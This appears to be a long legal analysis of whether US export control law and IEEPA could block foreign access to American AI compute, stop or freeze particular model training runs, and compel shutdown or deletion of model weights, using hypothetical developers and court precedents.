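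A company would also find it harder to test these arguments in court because ECRA exempts Commerce's export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies. The company could still argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the statute, or it could risk a penalty and then contest it. But a data center operator that depends on American chips has good commercial reasons to avoid both.

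### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Commerce had already used export controls against an American AI developer. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter that made the company withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all users. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

The likely legal basis is a power known as "is informed". BIS can tell a company by letter that it needs a license for a particular item, destination or use, even when no published rule requires one. In August 2022, the bureau used such letters to immediately stop Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China, several weeks before the corresponding rules came out. The November 2026 rule adds a similar power over shipments to data centers. Such a letter requires no emergency declaration, advance notice or public comment.

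The power is harder to apply to an AI model than to a chip. People use Anthropic's models on the company's servers, and BIS had long advised that this kind of access was not an export. The AI Diffusion Rule did create a control on model weights, but Anthropic's users do not receive the weights, and BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Commerce might have argued that the models' answers could contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a weapon. Under ECRA, releasing that technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export, so blocking users abroad would not have been enough. A company that could not tell which of its users in the United States were foreign persons would have had to block everyone.

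The administration describes its review of new models as voluntary. An executive order issued the same month called for government access to top models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice. The letter supports that description, since Anthropic could not offer two finished products to anyone, even American customers, until the government relented.

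Even if an export license requirement can force a company to withdraw a model from users, it gives Commerce no obvious power to stop a company that releases nothing from training a model on its own machines in the United States.

### The gap inside the United States

The text of the November rule does not cover data centers in the United States, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the new control uses the phrase "wherever located". The license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. As National Law Review points out, chips installed in an American data center have not been exported, and the rule's note on customer checks refers to the "foreign data center". The bureau's stated aim was to control computing power "located in foreign data centers".

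Suppose a developer in Shanghai wants to rent 1,000 H100s, which have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 15.8 million. If the chips were in Malaysia, the supplier or the operator would need a license. If they were in Virginia, an American provider could rent them out without one. The provider would also have no specific duty to identify the customer, because Commerce has not finalized the cloud customer rule it proposed in 2024.

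The new rule could therefore push some Chinese demand toward American data centers. That may be better for security than having the demand go to Malaysia, because American officials can investigate a provider in Virginia more easily, and the provider can switch off the machines as soon as it receives a lawful order. Commerce would still need a legal basis for that order, and export law provides one only in limited circumstances.

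ECRA does let Commerce control some activities by Americans even when no item moves. These activities must relate to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or foreign military, security or intelligence services, among a few other subjects. An American provider that knowingly trained a model for a Chinese intelligence agency could therefore need a license. Commerce would find it much harder to use this power against an ordinary commercial developer whose model might one day help the Chinese military.

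The finished model is also lightly controlled. A Chinese developer that trained a model in Virginia would want to copy the weights home, and sending a file abroad can be an export. But the November rule formally removed the Biden administration's control on advanced model weights. No export control now specifically covers them, so Commerce would have to rely on more general restrictions, such as those on military uses or Entity List companies, or send the provider a letter.

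### ECRA and IEEPA compared

IEEPA can fill much of this gap because it covers transactions in property as well as the movement of items, and a Chinese customer's rental contract in Virginia supplies the foreign interest the Act requires.

| | ECRA | IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Commerce judges that a control serves national security or foreign policy | The President finds an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad |
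| Emergency declaration | Not needed | Needed, and lapses each year unless renewed |
| Services | Covered only in part, mainly through restrictions on items and on Americans' support for certain weapons and foreign security services | Covered if a foreign person has an interest in the property involved, subject to the Act's exemptions |
| Data centers abroad | Covered if they use controlled chips, whoever owns them | Covered if the owner or the property is under US jurisdiction |
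| Judicial review | Exempt from the APA, though constitutional claims and claims that Commerce exceeded the statute remain | Agencies' decisions are generally open to challenge under the APA |
| Speed | A letter can take effect on receipt, and a rule on publication | An order can take effect on signature |

Speed is not a strong reason to prefer either statute. Commerce can stop one company with a letter, and a President can sign an IEEPA order the same day. The November rule took effect only four days after its release, although officials must have spent much longer drafting it.

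IEEPA's emergency requirement is easier to meet because several emergencies concerning technology are already in force. But a President must still explain the threat publicly and connect it to a foreign source. Under ECRA, Commerce must consider the effect on the American economy, but it does not have to find that any particular threat exists.

The risk of losing in court gives the government a reason to choose ECRA whenever either statute would work. Xiaomi and TikTok both won early rulings against measures based on IEEPA. A company that received an export control letter would have fewer grounds to sue.

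ECRA also works better against foreign-owned data centers. If a Malaysian company rents Nvidia chips in a Johor data center to a Chinese developer, American export law applies to the chips even though no American is party to the contract. An IEEPA ban on providing services would not normally bind the Malaysian company. The President could threaten to designate it, but that is much harsher than requiring a license.

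## How would an order blocking foreign access to US compute work?

The President could order American cloud companies to stop serving particular foreign developers, or everyone in a foreign country, and the order could take effect the day he signed it. Within hours, providers could switch off the accounts they recognized. Finding customers that rent through subsidiaries and resellers would take much longer, and the order would not by itself keep them from moving to a foreign cloud.

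Suppose American intelligence learns that Alder and Birch, two AI developers in the same foreign state, are training models to attack power grids. Alder rents 6,000 H100 chips in Virginia directly from an American cloud company. Birch rents chips in the same company's Frankfurt data center through a reseller in Singapore. Their home state, like China, is on the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries, but Americans may generally sell services there.

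### Four possible instruments

| Instrument | Authority | Findings needed | Earliest effect | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designating Alder and Birch | The 2015 cyber order | Treasury determines that each company meets the order's criteria for harmful cyber activity | Same day | Almost all dealings with the two companies and any company they own at least half of |
| Banning compute services to their country | A new executive order under IEEPA | The President ties the ban to a foreign threat and a declared emergency | Day of signature | Every customer in the country, but only the services that the order names |
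| Supply-chain transaction review | The 2019 supply-chain order | Commerce finds a foreign interest, technology from a foreign adversary's companies, and an undue or unacceptable risk | About 86 days if everyone uses the full time allowed, or sooner in an emergency | Mainly products and services that the adversary's companies supply |
| Special measures | The 2021 cloud order | Commerce has reasonable grounds to find a pattern of hacking by the customer, or significant hacking from the country | 180 days after Commerce finalizes its identity rule | Cloud accounts of one person or one country |

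Only designation could take effect within a day without a new executive order. The President could also sign a country ban within a day if officials had a draft ready.

#### Designating the developers

The cyber order covers activity intended to attack a power grid, even if the attack hasn't happened yet. President Biden set the current criteria in the White House's *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025). Under them, the activity need only be "reasonably likely" to threaten the country, and an attempt is enough. The Treasury Secretary must first consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of State. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* notes that Biden's order removed an earlier requirement that the threat be "significant", although the word remains in a clause on break-ins.

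The case against Alder and Birch would depend on evidence of their purpose. OFAC reads "cyber-enabled" to include acts done mainly through computers, so a training run could qualify if intelligence showed the developers intended to attack the grid. Treasury could also argue that they were giving technological support to the state's hackers. The case would be much weaker against a company that was building a general model with strong hacking skills but had no known plan to misuse it.

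Alder might have rented its chips through a Delaware company. Treasury could not designate that company under the cyber order, because the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) limited the criteria to foreign persons. But once Treasury designated Alder, the freeze would automatically cover the Delaware company if Alder owned at least half of it. If the ownership was unclear, Treasury could freeze the account while it investigated.

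Officials might not need an order to stop Alder. Cloud contracts generally forbid hacking, and a provider that saw convincing intelligence could close the account on its own, as Amazon did with the Funnull accounts it knew about. An order would still help a provider that feared a lawsuit, because IEEPA protects companies from liability for what they do in good faith to comply.

#### Banning services to the country

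A ban on supplying compute to an entire country would be broader, and for most countries it would need a new order. Russia is an exception because OFAC could add rented AI chips to its existing bans on services to Russia. Iran and North Korea already face bans on nearly all American services. No existing order gives Treasury similar power over services to China.

The President could probably base the new order on the existing cyber emergency, since the threat in this example is a cyberattack from abroad. A different kind of threat might require a new declaration.

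The ban's effect would depend on its wording. The Russian bans are based on the customer's location, so under similar wording Birch could rent chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. The order could prevent this by using the November 2026 export rule's test, which is based on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. It could also use that rule's threshold, equivalent to 758 H100 chips, to exempt ordinary business accounts.

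An order could also conceivably cover all foreign customers, wherever they are, because each has an interest in its own rental contract. But the President may use IEEPA's powers only to deal with the threat he has declared, and he would struggle to explain how cutting off a Japanese carmaker protects the grid from hackers in another country.

A requirement to check every large foreign customer would be easier to justify. LawAI suggests that the government could use IEEPA to create a partial licensing regime by making transactions conditional on safety and security evaluations. Its examples involve subscriptions to AI models, but the same approach could apply to compute. Providers could keep a foreign customer above the threshold only after verifying who owned it and perhaps what it was training.

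#### Reviewing the transaction

The supply-chain power does not fit Alder and Birch, because they are only customers and the supplier is American. The Commerce Department's *ICTS Transaction Review Rule* (2024) covers AI and advanced computing and accepts a foreign interest "of any nature whatsoever", but the technology must also come from companies tied to a foreign adversary. When it issued the rule, the department explained that a foreign person's tangential interest in the property would not be enough.

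Commerce could try to stretch the rule, which treats technology as an adversary company's product if that company "operates, manages, maintains, repairs, updates, or services" it. A customer that rents whole machines manages their operating systems. But this reading would use a power over what Americans buy to control what they sell, which makes it a poor basis for an urgent order. The power would work better against a Chinese cloud company that ran its own data center in the United States.

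The review is also slow. Other departments have 21 days to comment on Commerce's assessment, and Commerce must then give them at least 21 days' notice of its proposed initial decision. The companies have 30 days to respond, and the departments have 14 days to object to the final decision. These periods add up to 86 days, four weeks longer than the 58-day training run described earlier. Commerce may depart from the procedure if following it in full would likely cause "unusual and extraordinary harm" to national security, but this exception does not widen the range of transactions it can review.

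The special measures fit the example better, but Commerce cannot use them until it issues a final identity rule. Amending the 2021 order to remove that condition would be no quicker than signing a new ban.

### Who would have to obey

The order clearly applies to Alder's account, because the provider is American and the chips are in Virginia. Whether it applies in Frankfurt depends on how the provider has organized its business. If the data center belongs to a branch, which is an office of the American company itself, the order applies. If a German subsidiary owns the data center and signs the contracts, most IEEPA orders would not bind the subsidiary, because it is a separate foreign company.

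The gap may be smaller in practice, since a subsidiary often depends on its parent's software and engineers. An order could forbid Americans to help the subsidiary serve a banned customer. Commerce's supply-chain rule similarly bars Americans, wherever located, from approving, financing or facilitating a foreign person's transaction that would be illegal for an American. Congress went further with Iran in 2012, making American parent companies liable when foreign companies they own or control deal with the country.

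A President might claim that IEEPA already extends to foreign subsidiaries, because it covers any person "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Some companies asked Commerce to define that phrase in its supply-chain rule so that it clearly excluded them. Commerce kept the original wording, which leaves the question open.

The Singapore reseller is a foreign company with no American parent, but IEEPA also makes it illegal to cause someone else's violation. If the reseller hid Birch's identity from the American provider, it could be liable for causing the provider to break the ban. In 2017, the Singapore company CSE Global and its subsidiary agreed to pay OFAC about $12 million because the subsidiary's dollar payments for work in Iran had caused American banks to violate sanctions. The provider could be fined too, even if the reseller had deceived it. According to Mondaq, officials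 can impose civil penalties for most sanctions violations without proving knowledge or intent, though they treat either as an aggravating factor.

A ban on American services would not cover a Malaysian cloud that owned its chips, though export controls might still apply to the chips. Under the cyber order, Treasury may also sanction any foreign person that provides goods or services to someone it has already blocked. Once it designated Alder and Birch, any foreign cloud that rented them chips would therefore risk losing its American suppliers and banks. A country ban would not include this threat, known as a secondary sanction, unless the President wrote it into the order.

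Foreign governments sometimes help as well. On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips across Southeast Asia, to the Entity List, which restricts exports to it. Malaysia went further and said it would advise its data centers not to host Megaspeed, lease it space or offer it services, according to ABC Color's *Malasia aconseja a centros de datos a cortar vínculo con Megaspeed* (2026).

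### Finding the customers

A provider can obey an order quickly only if it knows who its customers are. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out very large amounts of compute check their customers as banks do. They argued that the government could control remote access more precisely than chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer uses and suspend access at any time. Those advantages disappear if the customer hides its identity by renting through another company.

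Offshore compute rentals to Chinese companies became extremely common across Asia after 2022, and Megaspeed is the best-documented example, according to the Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling*. Megaspeed is not an American provider, but its records show that a supplier's paperwork may reveal little about who uses the machines.

Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* describes an entry in Megaspeed's records for a $2.12 billion refundable deposit on 615 computing systems. The customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. If each system was a 72-chip rack of the kind Megaspeed advertised, the entry covers 44,280 chips, more than twice as many as in the 58-day example. The records do not identify the end users or show whether Chinese companies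 used the chips remotely.

Apex's parent was not hard to find. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* traces Apex's ownership through a Cayman Islands company to Alibaba, which also leases the building where Apex has its registered address. A provider that checked only where Apex was registered would have recorded a Singapore company and missed Alibaba, which it would have found by following the chain of ownership.

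Other connections are disputed. The Straits Times lists MSFusion, a Malaysian company, as a Megaspeed subsidiary. A week before Commerce put both companies on the Entity List, MSFusion denied any equity links with Megaspeed, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

The government also took a long time to act. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. By June 2025, Nvidia had stopped selling to the company and American agents had inspected its sites, according to Global News, but the listing came 17 months later. Politics may explain part of the delay. Treasury Secretary Bessent said several departments had wanted the listing for months, VOA reports. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

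Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and an internal Nvidia inquiry found no evidence that chips had been diverted, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026).

Written promises from customers are weak protection. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, says it obtained export permits and signed agreements against resale before it sent a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips to a Malaysian buyer in late 2025. The rack later turned up in a Shanghai data center, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

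An emergency order could put the burden of proof on the customer. Providers would have to suspend any account above the threshold unless they could establish who ultimately owned the customer and, for a reseller, who was using the chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the November export rule puts a similar burden on hardware sellers. Some honest companies would lose access for days while they found their documents, but few customers rent enough chips to exceed the threshold.

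Birch might respond by dividing its rental among shell companies. Ten companies renting 700 H100s each would each stay below the threshold of 758 and together have 7,000 chips. But training one large model efficiently requires very fast connections between the chips. The companies would have to either ask the provider to link their machines, which ought to make the provider suspicious, or accept much slower training across separate clusters.

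### What a provider can see

Providers can learn a fair amount about a customer's work without reading its files. A provider knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long, and it can measure their power use and network traffic. Governing Through the Cloud, a 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues, argued that providers already have most of the information they would need to tell whether a customer was training a large model or running a finished one, and roughly how much compute the customer had used.

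The provider's estimate of compute would be rough. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If training ran at 30 to 50 percent of that speed, the total would be between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵, so the provider could not be sure whether this customer had exceeded a limit of 10²⁵ operations. A limit on the number or combined speed of the chips would be easier to apply quickly, because the provider could check it against the rental contract.

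The provider couldn't tell from these measurements what the model was for. Training a model to attack power grids could produce the same pattern of power use and network traffic as training one to write ordinary software. The provider might look for clues in the training data, but Alder could encrypt its stored files, and routine inspections would alarm customers with trade secrets or medical records on the same cloud.

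Intelligence agencies would therefore have to identify the developers. Providers could then confirm the size of the run and search for related accounts, for instance those with shared payment details or internet addresses. Officials might have to reveal some of what they knew to get that help, which could endanger their sources.

### Where the developers could go next

An order that interrupted a training run would not necessarily destroy the work. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, so they can resume after a failure. If Alder lost access on day 40 of a 58-day run and had copied its latest checkpoint home, it would need only 18 more days on a similar cluster, or 72 days on one a quarter of the size.

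Finding that cluster has become harder. The November rule restricts large rentals in foreign data centers, and Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. But data centers in those countries already hold many chips, and the rule's grace period for existing services runs until February 2027.

Developers in China could also use chips inside the country. The Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba is counting on its own increasingly sophisticated chips to make up for lost access to rented ones. According to Mondaq, the Trump administration approved sales of some advanced American chips to customers in mainland China in December 2025. Smuggled chips are another source, although the single rack that reached Shanghai would hold far too few to replace Alder's 6,000.

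An order against American providers would probably delay a well-funded developer by weeks or months. The delay could be very useful if electricity companies used it to fix the weaknesses the model was meant to exploit. A smaller developer with no chips of its own might have to give up.

It is less clear how many Chinese developers rent large clusters inside the United States. The largest known rentals were in Southeast Asia, where a ban on American providers might have had little effect. The ban would matter more if the November rule pushed those customers toward data centers in Virginia.

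### Lawful customers and retaliation

Designating Alder and Birch would mostly harm the two companies and their business partners. A country ban without a threshold would also affect hospitals, universities and the local offices of American companies. Many of them would need time to move their records. Some providers would probably also cut off customers the order did not cover, as software companies did in Russia.

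The usual remedy is a general license that gives customers a few weeks to retrieve their files, but here it would also let Alder download its latest checkpoint. The President could prevent that by limiting the general license to accounts below the threshold and requiring larger customers to apply individually. The hospital could then recover its records, while Alder's files would stay on the provider's servers until officials decided what to do with them.

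China has retaliated against much milder measures than a compute ban. Within weeks of the Pentagon's June 2026 accusations against Alibaba and Baidu, China barred ten American companies, including rare earth producers, from receiving Chinese goods with both civilian and military uses, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China Strikes Back at U.S. Sanctions With New Export Ban* (2026). On November 17, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new limits on remote access, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

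American cloud companies with staff or partners in China could also be sued there for obeying the order. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out foreign measures that discriminate against them, and IEEPA's protection from liability would be of little use in a Chinese court.

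## Could IEEPA stop a particular training run?

The President could almost certainly use IEEPA to stop a foreign developer's training run on rented American chips. He probably could not use it to stop an American company from training a model in the United States on chips it owns and with American money. Many runs fall between these cases because a large American developer may have foreign investors, lenders and customers. The answer then depends on whether a court would find that those foreigners have an interest in the property the run uses.

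### How slight an interest is enough

Courts have read "any interest" very broadly. In *Regan v. Wald* (1984), Americans who wanted to visit Cuba challenged Treasury rules that stopped them from paying for hotels and meals there. They argued, among other things, that the power to regulate foreign property had never included travel. The U.S. Supreme Court said this argument "borders on the frivolous", because a payment for a meal in Cuba involves property in which a Cuban has an interest. It upheld the restrictions 5–4. The case arose under the Trading with the Enemy Act, but the Court noted that IEEPA's grant of power follows the same language.

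The foreign interest is harder to see when an American organization owns the property outright than when travelers buy directly from Cubans. In December 2001, Treasury froze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that worked in about 25 foreign countries and territories. The charity argued that no foreigner had an interest in the money because an American corporation owned it.

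The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill* (2002). It looked at who benefited from the property and how they could use it, and gave legal title little weight. Judge Easterbrook imagined Osama bin Laden putting his fortune into an Illinois trust run by an American bank, with instructions to buy weapons for al-Qaeda. The bank would legally own the money, but al-Qaeda would still get the weapons. Global Relief spent its funds abroad for the benefit of non-citizens, so the court held that the Act covered the funds.

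In the D.C. Circuit's *Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development v. Ashcroft* (2003), a Texas charity similarly argued that the government could block property only if a foreigner had a legally enforceable interest in it. The court disagreed, relying partly on OFAC's definition, which covers an interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". There was evidence that the charity had raised money for Hamas and that Hamas officials had given it funds.

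These decisions have limits. The Seventh Circuit wrote that a foreign beneficial interest does not automatically justify a freeze, and Judge Cudahy added that the interest "may in some cases be tenuous". In a footnote to *Regan v. Wald*, the U.S. Supreme Court listed powers that Congress left out of IEEPA, including the power to regulate purely domestic transactions. An AI company also differs from both charities because it normally holds its chips and money for its own profit, though it may sell its products abroad.

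### What counts as property

The main modern limit comes from a case about Tornado Cash, cryptocurrency software that mixes many users' deposits so that outsiders cannot trace who sent money to whom. Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. The sanctions covered its "smart contracts", which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. In 2020, the developers had permanently given up the ability to change or remove at least 20 of these programs, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants.

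Six Tornado Cash users sued and won in the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally exclude others from it. Nobody could exclude anyone from Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs, and even the North Korean hackers could still use them after the sanctions. The court therefore held that the programs were not property and that Treasury could not block them under IEEPA.

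Treasury had cited its own definition of property, which includes contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". The Fifth Circuit answered that a contract needs two parties and that the programs were tools for providing a service. It also interpreted the statute itself, because the Supreme Court had recently ended deference to agencies on unclear laws. That change weakens *Holy Land*, where the court deferred to Treasury's definition, more than *Global Relief*, where the court relied on the statute's purpose.

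The law firm Bracewell (2024) called the ruling a surprising reversal, since a lower court had sided with Treasury in 2023. The ruling binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

*Van Loon* would not help most developers in the middle of a training run. The court did not decide what counts as an "interest", accepted that people can own rights under contracts, and distinguished the unchangeable programs in that case from ones a developer could still control. Chips, a cloud contract and an unreleased file of weights all have owners who can exclude others.

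### Four training runs

| Who trains the model | Dealing that an order could prohibit | Would that stop the run? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign developer on an American cloud | The provider's supply of compute | Yes, at once |
| An American developer abroad | Payments to a foreign cloud, landlord or power company | Yes, but the developer could resume at home |
| An American developer at home, with foreign shareholders, lenders or customers | Dealings in the shares, the loan or the subscriptions | Usually not, unless a foreign lender has a claim on the chips or a foreign customer has commissioned the model |
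| An American developer at home, with no foreign ties | None that clearly qualifies | No |

#### A foreign developer on an American cloud

The developer would probably lose if it argued that it owns none of the chips and merely buys a service from an American company. Its contract gives it a right to computing capacity, and it also owns the data and partly trained weights on the provider's disks. *Van Loon* actually helps the government here because the Fifth Circuit agreed that a customer can own a right to services.

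The developer would do better to argue that its model had nothing to do with the declared emergency. But the President could then declare a new emergency, since a foreign developer building a dangerous model would usually count as a foreign threat.

#### An American developer training abroad

Suppose Cedar, an American AI company, trains a model in Norway. If it rents chips from a Norwegian cloud company, the contract gives a foreign company an interest in the transaction. If Cedar owns the chips and the building, it still has to buy electricity, probably from a Norwegian supplier. The President could forbid Cedar from paying the supplier, and the data center could not run for long without power. But the order might not bind a Norwegian subsidiary that ran the data center.

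*Regan v. Wald* supports the government, because the travelers in that case were also Americans paying foreign businesses. But Treasury was trying to keep hard currency out of Cuba, so the recipients were connected to the threat. A Norwegian power company has no connection to whatever makes Cedar's model dangerous. Cedar could therefore argue that officials were using its electricity bill as a pretext to control American research.

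Even a valid order might achieve little. Cedar could copy its latest checkpoint to Ohio and continue training there. The President might try to ban importing the checkpoint, but Cedar owns it, and the exemption for informational materials might protect the transfer. LawAI considers it uncertain whether the Act's exemptions cover sending weights overseas, and the same uncertainty would apply to importing them.

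#### Foreign shareholders, lenders and customers

Now suppose Cedar trains the model in Ohio on its own chips. A foreign state's investment fund holds 8 percent of Cedar's shares, a Japanese bank has lent it $2 billion, and thousands of foreign companies subscribe to its models.

The President could freeze the fund's shares, which would prevent the fund from selling them or collecting dividends. The training run would continue, because the fund owns part of Cedar and has no direct claim on its chips. If blocked investors together owned at least half of Cedar, OFAC's ownership rule would freeze the whole company. To freeze Cedar over the fund's 8 percent stake, officials would have to argue that the fund benefits indirectly from everything Cedar owns.

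OFAC's definition includes indirect interests. But if any foreign shareholding counted as an interest in a company's property, the President could control most of the economy in an emergency, because almost every large public company in the United States has some foreign shareholders. The exclusion of purely domestic transactions would then exclude very little. A court that followed *Global Relief* would probably ask whether the fund could control Cedar's chips or whether Cedar used them mainly for the fund's benefit. Neither would be true of a passive investor with an 8 percent stake.

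The loan gives the government a better argument if the bank took the chips as security. OFAC's definition of property, which the Fifth Circuit quoted in full, lists pledges and liens, so the Japanese bank would have an interest in the chips themselves. IEEPA covers the "use" of property in which a foreign national has an interest. Read literally, the Act would let the President forbid Cedar from running the chips.

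Cedar would argue that the bank has no say over what Cedar trains and nothing to do with the threat. Cedar could also try to refinance with an American bank, which would remove the foreign interest. The President can prohibit repayment of a foreign lender, because repayment is a transaction, but an order that kept the loan in place just to preserve power over the chips would look contrived. A judge might well reject such an order, even though the statute's wording seems to allow it.

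Because some of Cedar's customers are foreign, the President could forbid it to sell subscriptions abroad, or allow those sales only after the kind of safety evaluation that LawAI suggests. A ban would reduce Cedar's income but would not stop a run that Cedar could already afford to finish. However, if a foreign customer had commissioned the model and would own it, the President could end the run by forbidding Cedar to do the work.

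The export control letter that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much pressure a rule about foreign users can put on an American developer. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), the Commerce Department cited reports that people could override the model's safeguards and use it to create cybersecurity threats. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to block every foreign national from using the model. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, called this use of export controls unprecedented. An IEEPA order against foreign customers could have a similar effect on a finished model, but it would not stop the company from training the next one.

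#### A wholly domestic run

Finally, suppose Cedar has only American owners, lenders and customers. Officials could still look for some other foreign interest. Cedar might have a warranty from a Taiwanese manufacturer, or its training data might include books whose copyrights belong to foreign authors. OFAC's definition covers copyrights as well as "future" and "contingent" interests, so a government lawyer could even point to foreigners who might buy the model one day.

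These arguments are weak because, if they succeeded, hardly any American business would count as domestic. Congress wrote IEEPA to stop presidents from using emergency economic powers on domestic business. Casey and colleagues note that the House committee's examples of the older law's domestic reach included the consumer credit controls that Franklin Roosevelt imposed in 1941. Cedar could also cite the U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 tariff decision, which counted the lack of any earlier example against a sweeping new use of IEEPA.

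Other laws might give the President more power over Cedar, but none fits well. LawAI described how he might use the Defense Production Act to direct scarce chips to companies that met safety conditions, or to order other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models. LawAI considered this unlikely and wrote in 2024 that no administration had used the power to allocate resources since the Cold War. A clause in the Communications Act of 1934 might let the President close data centers in an emergency, but only if a court accepted that they were the kind of "device" the law describes.

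Like LawAI's work, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) emphasizes the role of Congress. It argues that a regulator's authority must come from Congress, and it treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

### When the danger is an American company's own model

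The President could not use IEEPA if the danger was purely domestic, such as the risk that Cedar's engineers would lose control of the model or that an American terrorist would use it. A foreign interest in Cedar's chips would not change this, even if a Japanese bank had a lien on every chip.

The President would have to identify a danger from abroad, such as a foreign intelligence service trying to steal the weights or foreign hackers likely to misuse the model. That would probably be enough to declare an emergency, if the 2015 cyber emergency did not already cover it. Only a "substantial part" of the threat's source has to be outside the country, so the threat can involve an American model if the attacker is foreign.

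But the threat of theft does not give the would-be thief an interest in Cedar's chips. The President could freeze the property of the people behind the plot and forbid Americans to deal with them. He could perhaps stop Cedar from giving foreign contractors access to the weights. Those measures might make theft less likely, but Cedar could continue the run.

To stop the run itself, officials might quote the Seventh Circuit, which wrote that IEEPA is meant to control assets that "could be used by enemy aliens". Taken alone, those words could cover any model that an enemy might steal and use. But the court was explaining why money that an enemy is entitled to benefit from should not be protected just because someone else holds legal title to it. That is a poor comparison for Cedar, which would be trying to keep its weights away from foreign spies.

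The government would have more power over a stolen copy. The D.C. Circuit held that a foreign interest does not have to be legally protected, so officials could argue that a foreign thief has an interest in the file he stole. They could then forbid American companies to host or run that copy. Cedar's own copy would still be a separate file with no foreign interest in it.

### Freezing a run during an investigation

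In a crisis, officials might suspect that a foreign company was behind a training run but need weeks to prove it. IEEPA lets them freeze property while they investigate, and such a freeze can last for months. In the Global Relief case, Treasury froze the charity's assets on December 14, 2001, and did not designate it until October 18, 2002, 308 days later. That is more than five times as long as the 58-day training run described earlier. A developer that lost the use of its chips for that long could fall far behind its competitors even if the investigation cleared it.

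The Seventh Circuit held that Treasury did not have to give notice or a hearing before freezing assets, because a warning would let an enemy move them out of the country. That reasoning is at least as strong for model weights, which a developer can copy abroad in hours. If the freeze was unlawful, the owner could seek compensation from the government.

But this power covers only property in which a foreigner has an interest, so officials can't use it to pause computing merely because it is suspicious. During an investigation, they might freeze an account on good but incomplete evidence of foreign control while they establish who the foreigner is and what he has done. If they knew that Cedar had no foreign ties, opening an investigation would not give them power over its chips.

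Officials can also demand information without freezing anything. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section lets the President require anyone to give details of a covered transaction under oath, "before, during, or after" it takes place, and to produce the related contracts and accounts. Officials could therefore ask a cloud provider who was paying for a run and ask Cedar for its loan agreements.

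American companies also have constitutional protection that foreign ones may lack. In 2006, Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated whether the charity supported Hamas. A federal district court ruled in *KindHearts v. Geithner* (2009) that the freeze was a seizure subject to the Fourth Amendment's limits. According to a summary by the Charity & Security Network, an association of nonprofit groups, interfering with an owner's possession of property is enough to count as a seizure, even if the government doesn't take title.

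The government had relied on earlier cases, including *Holy Land*, but the judge said those cases dealt with a different question, whether a freeze was a "taking" of property under the Fifth Amendment. He did not decide whether the Fourth Amendment also applies to a final designation. If other courts agreed with him, officials might need a warrant based on probable cause before they froze an American developer's chips. A judge can issue a warrant within hours, so the delay could be short, but officials would need solid evidence of the foreign connection at the start.

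### Could an order compel a shutdown or the deletion of weights?

IEEPA lets the President "direct and compel" as well as prohibit. He could therefore order a cloud provider to disconnect a foreign developer's machines, although a ban on supplying compute would have the same result. The power to compel would be more useful for making the provider do more, such as move the developer's files to a secure server.

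There is precedent for using IEEPA to require action. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld orders that required banks and other holders of frozen Iranian assets to transfer them as part of the settlement of the Iranian hostage crisis. The orders also canceled American creditors' claims on those assets. But the assets belonged to Iran. The words "direct and compel" apply to the same foreign-linked property as the rest of the sentence in the statute, so they would not let the President order Cedar to shut down a wholly domestic run.

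The power to order deletion is more doubtful, even for a foreign developer's weights. The government could argue that IEEPA covers the "holding" of property, so if the President can forbid a provider to hold a file, the provider might have to delete it. But IEEPA allows confiscation only in connection with armed hostilities or a foreign attack, and a court might doubt that Congress let the President destroy property in emergencies that don't permit confiscating it. The owner could also demand compensation for the lost model.

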